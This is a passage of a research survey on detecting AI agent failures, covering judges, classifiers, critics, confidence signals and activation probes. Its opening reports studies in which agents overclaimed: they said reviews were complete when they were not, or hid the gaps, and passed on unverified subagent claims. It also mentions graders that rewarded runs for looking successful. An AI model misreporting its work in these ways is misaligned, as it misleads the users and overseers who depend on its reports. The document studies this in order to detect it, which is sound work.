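Each model made 100 reviews except Gemini, which refused the three scenarios involving code and made 40. Of all the reviews, 68% were incomplete, and 80% of those were misleading, meaning that the agent either claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap. Grok rarely made an explicit false claim but usually didn't mention the gap, so a measure that counted only explicit claims would make it look unusually honest.

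Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, such as an alarm whose response was switched off. Reviews that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for reviews that covered every file. Reviews that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but their readers knew that some defects might not have been reported.

In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents, which are additional agents that the main agent can delegate work to. With subagents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 81% to 94%, which Smyth and colleagues take as evidence that delegation doesn't make agents more honest. Delegation still benefited people receiving the reviews, because their chance of getting a misleading one fell from 46% to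 about 31%.

These rates apply to demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and used large collections of files partly because smaller ones didn't reliably produce overclaiming. Agents given shorter jobs would probably overclaim less often.

AI companies now look for similar behaviour and report on it in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's tests. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on claims from subagents without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic. A rate based on coding traffic isn't comparable with OverclaimBench's, because it depends on what people ask for. Most requests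 are probably easier to finish than a review of several hundred files.

OpenAI has also tried to reduce this behaviour through training. It attributed false claims by an earlier model, o3, to graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. It then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after this change, and 94% of their incomplete reviews were misleading. Smyth and colleagues didn't test o3, so the training may still have reduced overclaiming.

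### Agreement bias

Besides an agent's confident report, a judge's own tendency to approve whatever run it reads can cause false passes. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) call this agreement bias in *Let's Think in Two Steps*. They tested 14 judge set-ups on about 1,300 runs from VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks that often involve images, and OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. The judges saw screenshots and the agent's actions, and chose between success, partial success and failure, with partial success counted as failure.

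The judges passed between 80% and 96% of the successful runs. They also passed between 22% (GPT-5) and 66% (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) of the failed ones. In their written reasoning, judges often rationalized the agent's mistakes.

This happened even though the judges weren't shown the text the agents had written. Similarly, Advani found that removing the closing message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC only from 0.576 to 0.640. Still, researchers reported in January 2026 that changing only an agent's written reasoning can raise judges' false pass rates.

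Common ways of improving a model's answers had little effect. On VisualWebArena, a Gemini 2.5 Flash judge that reasoned step by step passed 53% of the failed runs. A majority vote among eight verdicts reduced this only to 52%, because the judge was about as likely to pass a failed run as to fail it, so the majority was often wrong too. Limiting the judge's answers to "success" and "failure" raised the false pass rate to 64%, presumably because the judge passed some runs it would otherwise have called partial successes.

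### Describing success before reading the run

Andrade and colleagues propose a remedy they call self-grounded verification. The judge first sees only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes how someone would normally complete such a task. It then receives the full run and its own description, and gives a verdict. A judge of the flight agent might write in advance that a completed refund should appear in the booking record as "processed". When it later reads "request accepted", it has a standard that the agent's run didn't influence.

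When a judge wrote its description and verdict in a single step, the description tended to follow what the agent had done, and the verdicts got worse. Oh and colleagues found a similar effect of order with BlackSwan, which worked better when the agent listed possible errors before looking for evidence.

| Judge | Successful runs passed, before → after | Failed runs passed, before → after |
|---|---|---|
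| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96% → 90% | 66% → 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% → 92% | 60% → 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% → 88% | 45% → 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% → 87% | 36% → 22% |
| GPT-5 | 86% → 85% | 22% → 13% |

Nearly all the judges became stricter with successful runs too, but in all 14 set-ups they gained more accuracy on failed runs than they lost on successful ones. If the method had only made them stricter, they would have lost about as much as they gained. Gemini 2.5 Flash's AUROC, calculated from its yes-or-no verdicts, rose from about 0.75 to 0.82.

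The better verdicts also helped agents finish tasks. In one test, a judge reviewed each run when the agent tried to stop, and sent the agent back with comments if the task seemed incomplete. The agent completed 45% of VisualWebArena tasks alone, 46% with an ordinary judge and 54% with a two-step judge. The ordinary judge raised token use to 1.5 times that of the agent alone, and the two-step judge raised it to 2.2 times. On OSWorld, the success rates were 22%, 24% and 27%, respectively.

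Even with the two-step method, GPT-5 passed about one failed run in eight, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite passed half. Andrade and colleagues attribute many of the remaining errors to the models' difficulty in combining information from images and text. Stronger judges showed less agreement bias, but all judges had more trouble with runs by stronger agents. Newer judges won't necessarily have lower false pass rates, because the agents they review are also improving.

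Some of the two-step judge's apparent mistakes are disputable. In one type of task, an agent has to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind, but it buys the first search result without comparing prices. The benchmark's program accepts this, while the judge rejects it because nothing in the run confirms that the product was the cheapest. The rejection counts as an error by the judge, but an agent that shops this way will often buy a product that isn't the cheapest.

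## Classifiers trained to predict success

A trained classifier learns to predict success from records of how similar runs turned out, which most model judges don't have. Advani's word-count detectors are a simple example. More elaborate classifiers use a language model, or the agent's token probabilities or internal activity.

### Building a classifier

An airline could label several thousand past runs of its flight agent as successes or failures. The labels could come from a program that looks up the refund record, a person who reviews the trace, or a model that judges it. The airline would then convert each trace into a list of numbers, called features, such as how many tool calls returned errors or how often the word "processed" appears.

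Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, calculates

p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)).

Here x is the list of features, w gives each feature a weight, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. Training means choosing the w and b that minimise the cross-entropy over n labelled runs:

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ [Yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − Yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)].

The first term applies only to successful runs and the second only to failed ones. A prediction of 0.9 gives a cross-entropy of about 0.11 if the run succeeds and 2.30 if it fails. As with the Brier score, predicting the true probability minimises the expected cross-entropy, but cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. Neural networks can also be trained to minimise it, using a more complicated formula for p.

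The airline also has to set some runs aside for testing. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that warns of failure during a run. They used 70% of their runs for training and 10% each to choose the best version of the model, set the alarm threshold and carry out the final test.

### Keeping tasks out of training

If developers split runs at random into training and test sets, the same tasks usually appear in both. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of its tasks and 10% of the time on the other half. A classifier that only memorised each task's success rate would have an AUROC of 0.90 on the test set but 0.5 on new tasks, because it uses no information about what the agent did.

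The size of this effect varies. For example, the AUROC of Advani's classifier fell much further on unseen τ²-Bench tasks than on unseen AppWorld tasks. Developers can avoid the problem by holding out whole tasks, or by calculating the AUROC within each task and averaging. They can also hold out all runs by one model or from one domain to test whether a classifier works on other models or domains.

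After each step, PrefixGuard converts the agent's action and the tool's reply into weighted word counts. A small recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of earlier steps, then estimates the risk that the run will fail within the next H steps. The labels come only from each run's final outcome. For H = 3, Huang and colleagues label the last four points of each failed run as risky and all other points as safe. With unlimited H, they label every point in a failed run as risky. They set the alarm threshold to flag about 10% of successful runs.

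| Benchmark | Failed runs caught (H = 3 / unlimited) | Average share of a failed run left at the alarm | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (web tasks) | 51% / 66% | 4% / 40% | 7% / 9% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 99.7% / 88% | 17% / 55% | 12% / 11% |
| SkillsBench (tasks with written skills) | 74% / 70% | 6% / 56% | 9% / 10% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 96% / 88% | 22% / 62% | 10% / 11% |

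The unlimited horizon gives much earlier warnings but misses more failures on three of the four benchmarks. Every task in the test set also appears in the training set, with about 270 training runs for each of TerminalBench's 89 tasks. The network may therefore raise some early alarms only because it recognises a task that agents usually fail. Huang and colleagues did not test it on unseen tasks or agents, so we don't know how much the reported performance is inflated, if at all. The results are still relevant to an operator whose customers keep making the same requests.

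PrefixGuard needs little compute. Training took two to five minutes on three of the benchmarks and up to about two hours on TerminalBench, and it doesn't call a language model during a run. Huang and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro to judge whether 200 partial runs would fail within three steps. On SkillsBench and TerminalBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did little or no better than guessing. The comparison favours PrefixGuard, because whether a run will fail within three steps depends partly on how long runs usually last, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had no earlier runs to learn this from.

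### Critics that read the trace

A critic is a language model trained to score runs. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built one for OpenHands, an open platform for coding agents. They divided conversations with real users into segments, each starting with a request and ending when the agent declared its work finished.

Users rarely report whether an agent succeeded. The researchers therefore measured code survival, the share of lines written in a segment that remained in the final merged code. They could calculate this for only 5,349 of 151,837 segments (4%). These segments are probably not typical, because conversations that produced nothing worth committing get no label.

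OpenAI's o3 model annotated every segment with 24 features so that the critic could learn from the rest. Thirteen describe the agent's behaviour, such as misunderstanding the request or skipping tests. Nine describe the user's next message, such as a correction or a sign of frustration, and two cover outside problems such as network failures. o3's input did not include whether the code survived. The critic, which has four billion parameters, learned to predict both the features and the outcome from the segment.

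The table shows how well different versions predicted whether all of a segment's code would survive, and how often they chose a successful attempt out of eight on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. The SWE-bench test used the 148 tasks on which some attempts succeeded and others failed.

| Training data | AUROC in real use | Success of chosen attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs only | 0.45 | 45.6% |
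| Real use added, outcomes only | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| Real use added, outcomes and 24 features | 0.69 | 73.8% |
| None (random choice) | 0.50 | 57.9% |

The critic trained only on benchmark runs was no better than guessing in real use. Passing a benchmark's tests seems to be weak evidence of whether people will keep the code.

The benefit of the 24 features depends on the outcome label. When Wang and colleagues predicted whether the code change was merged, adding the features lowered the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.58. When they counted a segment as successful if at least half of its code survived, the AUROC was only 0.54.

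Part of the critic's 15.9-point gain over random choice may come from recognizing which attempts came from the better model. Four of the eight attempts were by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. When the critic chose among four attempts by one model, it beat random choice by only 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus. The version without the 24 features transferred worse, gaining 7.0 points on Sonnet's attempts and losing 8.1 on Opus's.

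The critic's scores can also be used to decide when to stop making new attempts. Accepting the first attempt that scored above 0.5 took 1.35 attempts on average, and the success rate was 17.7 points higher than with random choice. Wang and colleagues report that this takes 83% fewer attempts than always making eight. It takes 35% more than always accepting the first attempt.

They also used the critic to select training data for a coding model. The model's success rate rose from 46.6% to 47.8%, or six more tasks out of 500. Training on segments whose code had survived raised it to 50.4%, so the critic was a weak substitute for real outcomes.

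A critic like this needs the full text of the trace and real outcomes, but not the agent's weights. It takes about 1.1 seconds per segment, while o3 takes 17 seconds to annotate the same features. It can process at most 64,000 tokens (pieces of text) and drops the oldest ones when a segment is longer. At least a tenth of the real segments exceeded that limit, so the critic may sometimes have scored work without having the original request in its input.

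### Confidence signals

A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) predicts success from these probabilities and how they change over a run. The simplest approach is to average them over the agent's last step, but this can miss uncertainty in earlier steps. For example, a flight agent might be very uncertain about which refund tool to use, then write a closing message made up of high-probability tokens.

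The method calculates 48 features, including the average confidence in the first and last steps, the variation in confidence within each step and the changes between steps, and puts them into the logistic regression formula above. The training loss includes a penalty on large weights, and one version of the penalty sets many weights to zero. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, this version had an AUROC of 0.752, compared with 0.699 for the average confidence in the last step and 0.655 for asking the agent for its confidence.

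Zhang and colleagues chose a simple model because labelled runs are expensive. With 100 to 400 runs from SimpleQA, its error was lower on average and varied much less than that of the neural networks they tried. Confidence at the start or end of a run was most often the strongest single feature, though the best combination of features differed between datasets.

Moving a classifier to a new dataset affected its ranking and calibration differently. Each cell gives the result for a classifier trained on other datasets, then the result for one trained on the target dataset.

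| Training data → test data | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA → HotpotQA (factual questions) | 0.732 / 0.729 | 0.070 / 0.082 |
| SimpleQA → GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.629 / 0.706 | 0.304 / 0.102 |
| MMLU-Pro → HLE (very hard expert questions) | 0.645 / 0.644 | 0.504 / 0.031 |
| Seven datasets → GAIA (planning and tool use) | 0.647 / 0.686 | 0.118 / 0.142 |

In the HLE row, the transferred classifier ranked runs as well as the one trained on HLE, but its probabilities were off by about 50 percentage points. A constant prediction could match the calibration error of 0.031 in the same row, so that figure is less impressive than it looks. Training on seven datasets gave better calibration on GAIA than training on GAIA itself, but worse ranking.

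This method needs labelled runs and access to token probabilities, which not every model provider offers. It doesn't need human feedback or the agent's weights, and the computation is almost instantaneous once the probabilities are available. Most of the tests involved questions with a correct answer, where the model's uncertainty is likely to be informative. Token probabilities would be less useful for predicting whether a fare rule the agent doesn't know about will block a refund, since the agent may be confident throughout.

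### Probes of internal activity

Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, trained linear probes on an agent's activations, the numbers that its model computes while processing text. These probes have the same form as logistic regression:

p = σ(W h + b).

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, taken at the last token of the trace so far. The researchers trained a separate W and b for each layer and each step. The agent was Llama-2-7B, a small, old model they had fine-tuned on ALFWorld or ScienceWorld tasks.

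One method labels individual steps, because a failed run can contain good steps. From each point in a run, it lets the agent continue several times and averages the final rewards. A statistical rule then compares this average with those of known successful and failed steps, with a target error rate of 10% for each group. The rule gives no label to a step that fits both groups or neither, which probably makes the remaining steps easier to classify.

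On familiar ScienceWorld tasks, accuracy was between 83% and 100% for the four layers that Kaur and colleagues report. On unseen tasks, it was at least 92% up to step 6, but mostly between 73% and 80% from step 7 to step 9. On ALFWorld, accuracy ranged from 60% to 95%. Kaur and colleagues suggest that ScienceWorld gave better labels because it rewards partial progress, while ALFWorld rewards only finished tasks.

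These figures seem to come from very small tests. Every ALFWorld accuracy is a multiple of 5%, as it would be with 20 test examples. One example would then change the accuracy by five points, so the differences between layers and steps are hard to interpret. Kaur and colleagues also tried pushing the agent's activations in the "success" direction at step 3, but this improved its accuracy on ScienceWorld by only 1.1%.

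Probes need access to the model's activations, so an airline that uses its agent's model through an ordinary API can't use them. They add almost no computation during a run, but labelling the steps for training takes a lot of work, because the environment has to be reset to each step so that the agent can continue from there several times. An airline could do this in a simulator but not with real refunds. It also can't simply reuse a probe on a different model, because that model's activations will have different meanings.

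### Comparing a run with earlier attempts

*Divergent Paths* avoids training a new classifier for each task by comparing a run with labelled runs of the same task. An existing text model converts each action and observation into a vector. A small network then combines these into a single vector z for the run. The network, which Gill and colleagues call Precog-RM, represents the task's known successes by their average vector c₊ and its known failures by c₋. The predicted probability of success is

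p = σ(d(z, c₋) − d(z, c₊)),

where d is distance. If a run is at distance 1 from the successes and 2 from the failures, p is σ(1), or about 0.73. During training, the network repeatedly receives a few labelled runs of one task and has to classify others, and the loss is the cross-entropy of those predictions.

Gill and colleagues calculated AUROC within each held-out task, so recognising difficult tasks could not raise the score. With one known success and one known failure, the AUROC was 0.87 on τ²-Bench. With four of each, the results depended on what the network had trained on.

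| Training | τ²-Bench | BFCLv3 (tool calls) | AgentClinic (simulated medicine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other tasks from the same benchmark | 0.923 | 0.879 | 0.793 |
| The other two benchmarks | 0.816 | 0.763 | 0.623 |
| None (random weights) | 0.829 | 0.807 | 0.678 |

Even a network with random weights scored 0.83 on τ²-Bench, so much of the signal comes from the comparison itself. Training on the wrong benchmarks made the predictions slightly worse than no training. The networks transferred better between agents. Those trained on one model's runs had an average AUROC of 0.795 on another's, and adding a second model's runs to the training data raised this to 0.835.

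Another version predicts the outcome of unfinished runs. On τ²-Bench, Gill and colleagues stopped a run when the predicted probability of either outcome exceeded 90%. This stopped 45% of runs early and saved 20% of all steps. The predictions for the stopped runs were right 84% of the time, so the network was somewhat overconfident.

On AgentClinic, the trace before the final diagnosis didn't always determine whether that diagnosis would be right. Gill and colleagues removed the final diagnosis from finished consultations and had the same model generate a new one ten times. For the three main models, between 17% and 34% of consultations produced a real mixture of right and wrong diagnoses. Even a perfect predictor using only the preceding trace could not have had an AUROC above about 0.89 to 0.95.

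The main requirement is earlier runs of the same task, including at least one success and one failure. Developers who train agents by repeating tasks already have such runs. A customer service operator might not, unless it can group similar requests and treat each group as one task. Grouping requests this way would differ from Gill and colleagues' test, in which all comparison runs started from identical instructions.

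### Errors in the labels

A classifier trained on a judge's verdicts learns to predict those verdicts. If a run's true probability of success is q, and the judge passes a share s of successes and f of failures, an ideal classifier will output

p = sq + f(1 − q).

For the flight judge, with s = 0.9 and f = 0.3, this is 0.3 + 0.6q, so a run with no chance of success scores 30%. The scores still rank runs correctly, and the airline could recover q if it knew the judge's error rates.

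This correction requires the judge to make mistakes equally often on all kinds of run. According to *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the errors of model-based verifiers are neither uniform nor independent. Suppose a judge passes 95% of successes, 80% of failures that the agent reports as successes and 10% of failures that the agent admits. A classifier trained on this judge's verdicts would give a score of 0.88 to a run with a 50% chance of success whose agent would confidently claim success whatever the outcome. It would give 0.78 to a run with an 80% chance whose agent would admit any failure. The classifier would therefore rank the run that is less likely to succeed higher, and a test that used the same judge's verdicts as ground truth would not reveal the mistake.

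A correction for one agent may also be wrong for another. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues more generally that a judge's error rates can depend on the traces it reads, so they may differ between agents.

No published study seems to have measured how a judge's errors carry over to a success classifier trained on its labels. The nearest evidence comes from training models to solve problems when some of the rewards are wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of labels wrong, most models did about as well as with clean labels. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% wrong labels in mathematics and science, while Llama models got worse at 50%.

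*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards, but acknowledges that the judges used for training and evaluation may share biases. Other researchers have found that noisy rewards reduce performance. None of these findings transfer directly to classifiers, because a model can learn to solve problems despite some bad rewards, but a classifier's scores reproduce any systematic bias in its labels.

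The errors can spread further if developers use the classifier's predictions as rewards. Gill and colleagues' most aggressive early-stopping test cut training computation by 63%, but the agent improved only 53% as much as it would have with ordinary training.

Zhang and colleagues got their labels from a Gemini 2.5 Pro judge, which agreed with human experts on 90% to 95% of a sample. That may be enough when half the runs succeed, but when only one in ten does, there could be as many wrong labels as real successes.

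Accurate labels can also reward bad behaviour. Huang and colleagues took 265 retail runs that τ²-Bench had marked as successful and checked them against five rules about orders and refunds. They found violations in 21 runs, including five in which the shop's tools had not rejected the offending action. A classifier trained on the benchmark's labels will treat all 21 as successes.

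## Task difficulty, single runs and calibrated probabilities

A predictor can score well by recognising hard tasks while learning nothing about which attempt at a task will fail, as the classifier that memorises success rates showed. To see where that classifier's AUROC of 0.90 comes from, suppose the flight agent handles two equally common types of request. It succeeds at 90% of simple seat changes and 10% of refunds on restricted tickets. A predictor that reads only the request gives every seat change a 90% chance of success and every refund a 10% chance. It is perfectly calibrated because the runs given each probability succeed at that rate.

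Its AUROC is also high. In 100 runs of each type there are 100 successes and 100 failures, which make 10,000 pairs.

| Successful run | Failed run | Pairs | Predictor's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat change | Refund | 90 × 90 = 8,100 | Right |
| Seat change | Seat change | 90 × 10 = 900 | Tied |
| Refund | Refund | 10 × 90 = 900 | Tied |
| Refund | Seat change | 10 × 10 = 100 | Wrong |

Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (8,100 + 900) / 10,000 = 0.90. But within each type of request, every run has the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5. The airline can use the scores to see that restricted refunds are hard, but not to identify which ten seat changes will fail.

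### Comparing attempts at the same task

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. One agent solved one repair task from the Django software project in nine of ten attempts and another task in only one of ten. In their preprint, they test how much of the reported success of failure predictors comes from such differences between tasks.

For each model and task, let S and F be the numbers of successful and failed runs, and let A be the AUROC among those runs alone. Within-task AUROC is the average of A, weighted by the number of pairs:

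A_within = Σ S·F·A / Σ S·F.

Only tasks with mixed results count. The ordinary, pooled AUROC is then

A_pool = w·A_within + (1 − w)·A_cross,

where w is the share of pairs that come from the same model and task, and A_cross is the AUROC for all other pairs. In the flight example w is 18%, but it shrinks quickly as tasks are added. With 500 tasks and ten attempts at each, it was about 0.07%. A predictor could rank every one of those same-task pairs wrongly and its pooled AUROC would hardly change.

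The study used four collections of repeated attempts.

| Collection | Runs | Tasks | Models | Model–task pairs with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | 80,036 | 3,591 | Three Llama-3 models | 22% |
| SWE-rebench (coding) | 67,074 | 6,306 | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 28% |
| LiveClawBench (ten domains) | 6,834 | 134 | 17 models | 22% |
| Latent Programming Horizons (coding) | 10,000 | 500 | Laguna-XS.2, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 41%, 35% |

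One baseline scores each SWE-agent run by how often the same model's other attempts at the task failed. It reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945 without using any information about the run itself. Published AUROCs for failure predictors are often between 0.85 and 0.94. On LiveClawBench, predicting from the benchmark's own difficulty rating and subject area gave an AUROC of 0.83, while predictors that read the trace scored between 0.73 and 0.75.

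Those trace-reading predictors used features such as message lengths, error words, repeated actions and the variety of tools. The researchers held out whole tasks for testing. On SWE-agent, the gap between the pooled and within-task results started large and narrowed as the runs went on.

| Turns observed | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
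| 20 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Within-task AUROC rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten even among runs that lasted at least ten turns, so the improvement isn't explained by shorter runs dropping out of the later rows. On SWE-rebench, within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from two turns to twenty, although pooled AUROC was about 0.66.

Systems built by other researchers did little better. EarlyEval, a released failure predictor, had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on SWE-rebench before the agent had done anything. Its within-task AUROC was exactly 0.5 at that point and still below 0.58 at the end of the runs.

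The timing of a test can also make a predictor look better than it is. Some researchers test predictors when a run is 25% complete, but that point can't be identified until the run ends. One reconstructed system scored 0.63 at the 25% point and 0.57 after a fixed number of turns that gave it a similar amount of evidence. The difference came largely from the information that the 25% point carries about the run's final length.

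Failures by stronger agents were harder to predict. Among the 17 LiveClawBench models, within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. This is only a correlation, since the models also differ in other ways. But it suggests that results from old or small agents may overstate how well a monitor would work today.

### Probes on the same tasks

An agent's internal activity might contain signs of failure that its messages don't. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this on the fourth collection, which records the exact tokens each model read. They replayed the runs, took the activations from four layers after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns, and trained linear probes to predict the outcome.

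The probes' average within-task AUROC was 0.509 for the Qwen model and 0.513 for Laguna. Only one combination of layer and turn was distinguishable from chance after correction for the number of tests, with an AUROC of 0.551 for Qwen. Probes on the activations could still identify the agent's software project almost perfectly, as well as the trace's length. But on Laguna's runs, a predictor using only the trace's current length had a higher pooled AUROC than the best probe at every checkpoint.

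The probes found an outcome signal that the researchers had planted, so they weren't simply broken. The Laguna test was large enough to detect a within-task AUROC of about 0.55 or more, so it rules out a strong signal but not a weak one. A linear probe could also miss information that a more complex one would find.

Ruan and colleagues reported that probes could predict failure from the first round of interaction. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues suggest that early signals like this may reflect task difficulty, though they didn't rerun those probes on the original tasks. Their results also don't rule out distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task. Gill and colleagues' comparison method did this fairly well on τ²-Bench, but it used the whole trace and compared it with labelled attempts at the same task. Early in a run, there may be little to detect because the decision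 that causes the failure may not have happened yet.

### Training an agent to state its chances

Hathidara trained an agent to predict its own outcomes. At each step, a Qwen2.5-7B agent writes an action and the probability that the whole attempt will succeed. It makes six attempts at each task, and the outcome of each attempt, Y, serves as the label for every step in it. The agent's reward for stating a probability c is

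1 − (c − Y)².

This is one minus the Brier score, so the agent earns most on average by stating the true probability.

The training signal for each step is

(Y − Ȳ) + (r − r̄),

where Ȳ and r̄ are averages over the attempts at that task. The first part rewards success. In the second, r combines the reward for accuracy with smaller terms that encourage the right format and, in different versions, moderate or varied probabilities.

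Hathidara first trained the model on recorded runs. The AUROC of the agent's confidence rose from 0.52 to 0.68 on ALFWorld, from 0.58 to 0.72 on TextWorld (text adventure games) and from 0.46 to 0.85 on WebShop. But a formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. Failed attempts often continue until they reach the step limit, so a high step number is itself a sign of failure. After Hathidara removed the part of the agent's confidence that these two features explained, the AUROC was still 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, compared with close to 0.5 before training.

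Hathidara then trained the agent as it acted in ALFWorld, using four versions of the reward. The table's first three rows cover only the first three steps of each attempt, where the step number can't help much.

| Measure | Before training | After training (four versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled AUROC | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| AUROC between tasks | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| AUROC within tasks | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |
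| Calibration error, all steps | 0.42 | 0.05–0.12 |

The large improvement in calibration is the least informative result, because much of it came from the agent learning that success was rare. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average stated probability fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. The agent also got better at ranking steps, as the share from successful attempts among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. It completed about as many tasks as before.

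Most of the gain in ranking came from comparing runs of different tasks. When Hathidara compared the same tasks before and after training, within-task AUROC fell slightly in all four versions, by amounts that could be due to chance. These comparisons used only 7 to 13 tasks, so a modest gain could easily have gone undetected. One version beat a control agent, trained only to use the right format, by 0.13.

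The biggest change was in how early the agent recognised a hard task. Before training, when it always chose its most likely output, it put its chance of success at exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks in one test. After training, pooled AUROC at the first step was between 0.64 and 0.70. The training signal helps to explain this. If all six attempts at a task fail, training rewards low confidence at every step, including the first. If some succeed, the first steps have conflicting labels even though the agent saw the same thing each time.

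TextWorld was an exception, with within-task AUROC over the first three steps rising by 0.07 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.13), although the gain disappeared over the full run. All the main results come from a small, old model trained once for each version of the reward, so it isn't clear whether a stronger agent would learn more about its individual attempts.

### Why calibrated steps don't make a calibrated run

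If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, a natural estimate of its chance of completing a 20-step run is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. This assumes that the steps are independent and that one failed step ruins the run.

Neither assumption is safe. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample to the first in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. Suppose both steps of a two-step run succeed if a coin lands heads and fail if it lands tails. A confidence of 50% in each step is calibrated, and the product is 25%, but the run succeeds half the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the confidence in each step is still calibrated, but the run never succeeds. If a run has 20 steps and each has a 95% chance of success, the probability that the whole run succeeds could be anything from 0% to 95%, depending on how the failures overlap.

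The correct product uses conditional probabilities:

P(no failed step) = P(step 1 works) × P(step 2 works | step 1 worked) × …

Lin and colleagues ran a Qwen3.5-9B agent on ALFWorld 512 times. They counted a step as wrong if it took the agent further from the goal, according to an expert planning program. Over 20 steps, the product of the average step success rates was 0.49, while the actual probability of no wrong step was 0.62. Errors tended to occur in the same runs, which left more runs without any.

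The second assumption doesn't hold when an agent can retry failed steps. If the flight agent notices every failed step and can retry it once, independently and with the same 95% chance of success, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time. The chance of completing all 20 steps rises from 36% to about 95%.

Real agents recover less reliably than that. In Lin and colleagues' Qwen runs, the agent regained the progress it lost through its first wrong step 60% of the time, but only 10% of the 201 runs with a wrong step succeeded. Zhu and colleagues' agent completed nearly all its tasks on the same benchmark despite many failed actions. The difference may be partly due to what each study counted as a failure, since an action that changes nothing does less damage than one that takes the agent further from its goal.

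Multiplying an agent's stated confidences can also compound its overconfidence at each step. Lin and colleagues tested this on chains of four unrelated questions. Calibration errors rose from 0.16 to 0.20 on single answers to 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence raised the estimate about ten times as much as the correlation did.

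Asking for the chance that the whole run will succeed avoids the multiplication, but the estimates can still be overconfident. The Qwen agent's estimates on ALFWorld were about 12 percentage points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. Runs still going after 40 steps are mostly failing, and the agent didn't lower its estimates enough. A single calibration error for all steps doesn't show this change. A Llama-3.1-8B agent did even worse. Its AUROC was 0.29, which means it tended to give higher probabilities to runs that failed than to runs that succeeded. A standard recalibration brought its calibration error to zero, but only by giving nearly every step the same probability.

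### Last, lowest or average confidence

Researchers also combine step confidences in ways other than taking their product, such as using the last, the lowest or the average. Suppose the flight agent is 95% confident in cancelling the ticket, 90% in booking the new seat, 50% in the refund call and 95% in its closing message. These methods give 95%, 50% and 82.5%, while the product is about 41%. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the geometric mean, here about 80%, which doesn't fall just because a run has more steps. For example, twenty steps at 95% have a geometric mean of 95%.

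In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) compared the last, lowest and average confidence of several agents, including an ordinary agent and one that kept its earlier confidence scores and reasons for doubt in memory.

| Agent and benchmark | AUROC (last / lowest / average) | Calibration error (last / lowest / average) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ALFWorld | 0.91 / 0.67 / 0.78 | 0.31 / 0.26 / 0.29 |
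| With memory of doubts, ALFWorld | 0.96 / 0.81 / 0.84 | 0.11 / 0.10 / 0.16 |
| Ordinary, WebShop | 0.86 / 0.61 / 0.76 | 0.34 / 0.33 / 0.34 |
| With memory of doubts, WebShop | 0.87 / 0.73 / 0.78 | 0.19 / 0.14 / 0.22 |

Confidence at the last step was best at ranking runs, while the lowest confidence at any step had slightly smaller calibration errors. These smaller errors may only reflect general overconfidence, which any lower number would partly correct. The lowest confidence also tends to fall as a run gets longer, even if nothing has gone wrong, because it is the minimum over more steps.

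By its last step, an ALFWorld agent can often see whether the object is in the right place, or that it has run out of steps. Its confidence at that step is therefore useful for reviewing finished work, but it comes too late for an operator to stop a run early. It could also mislead in the flight example, where the agent doubted the refund call and not the closing message.

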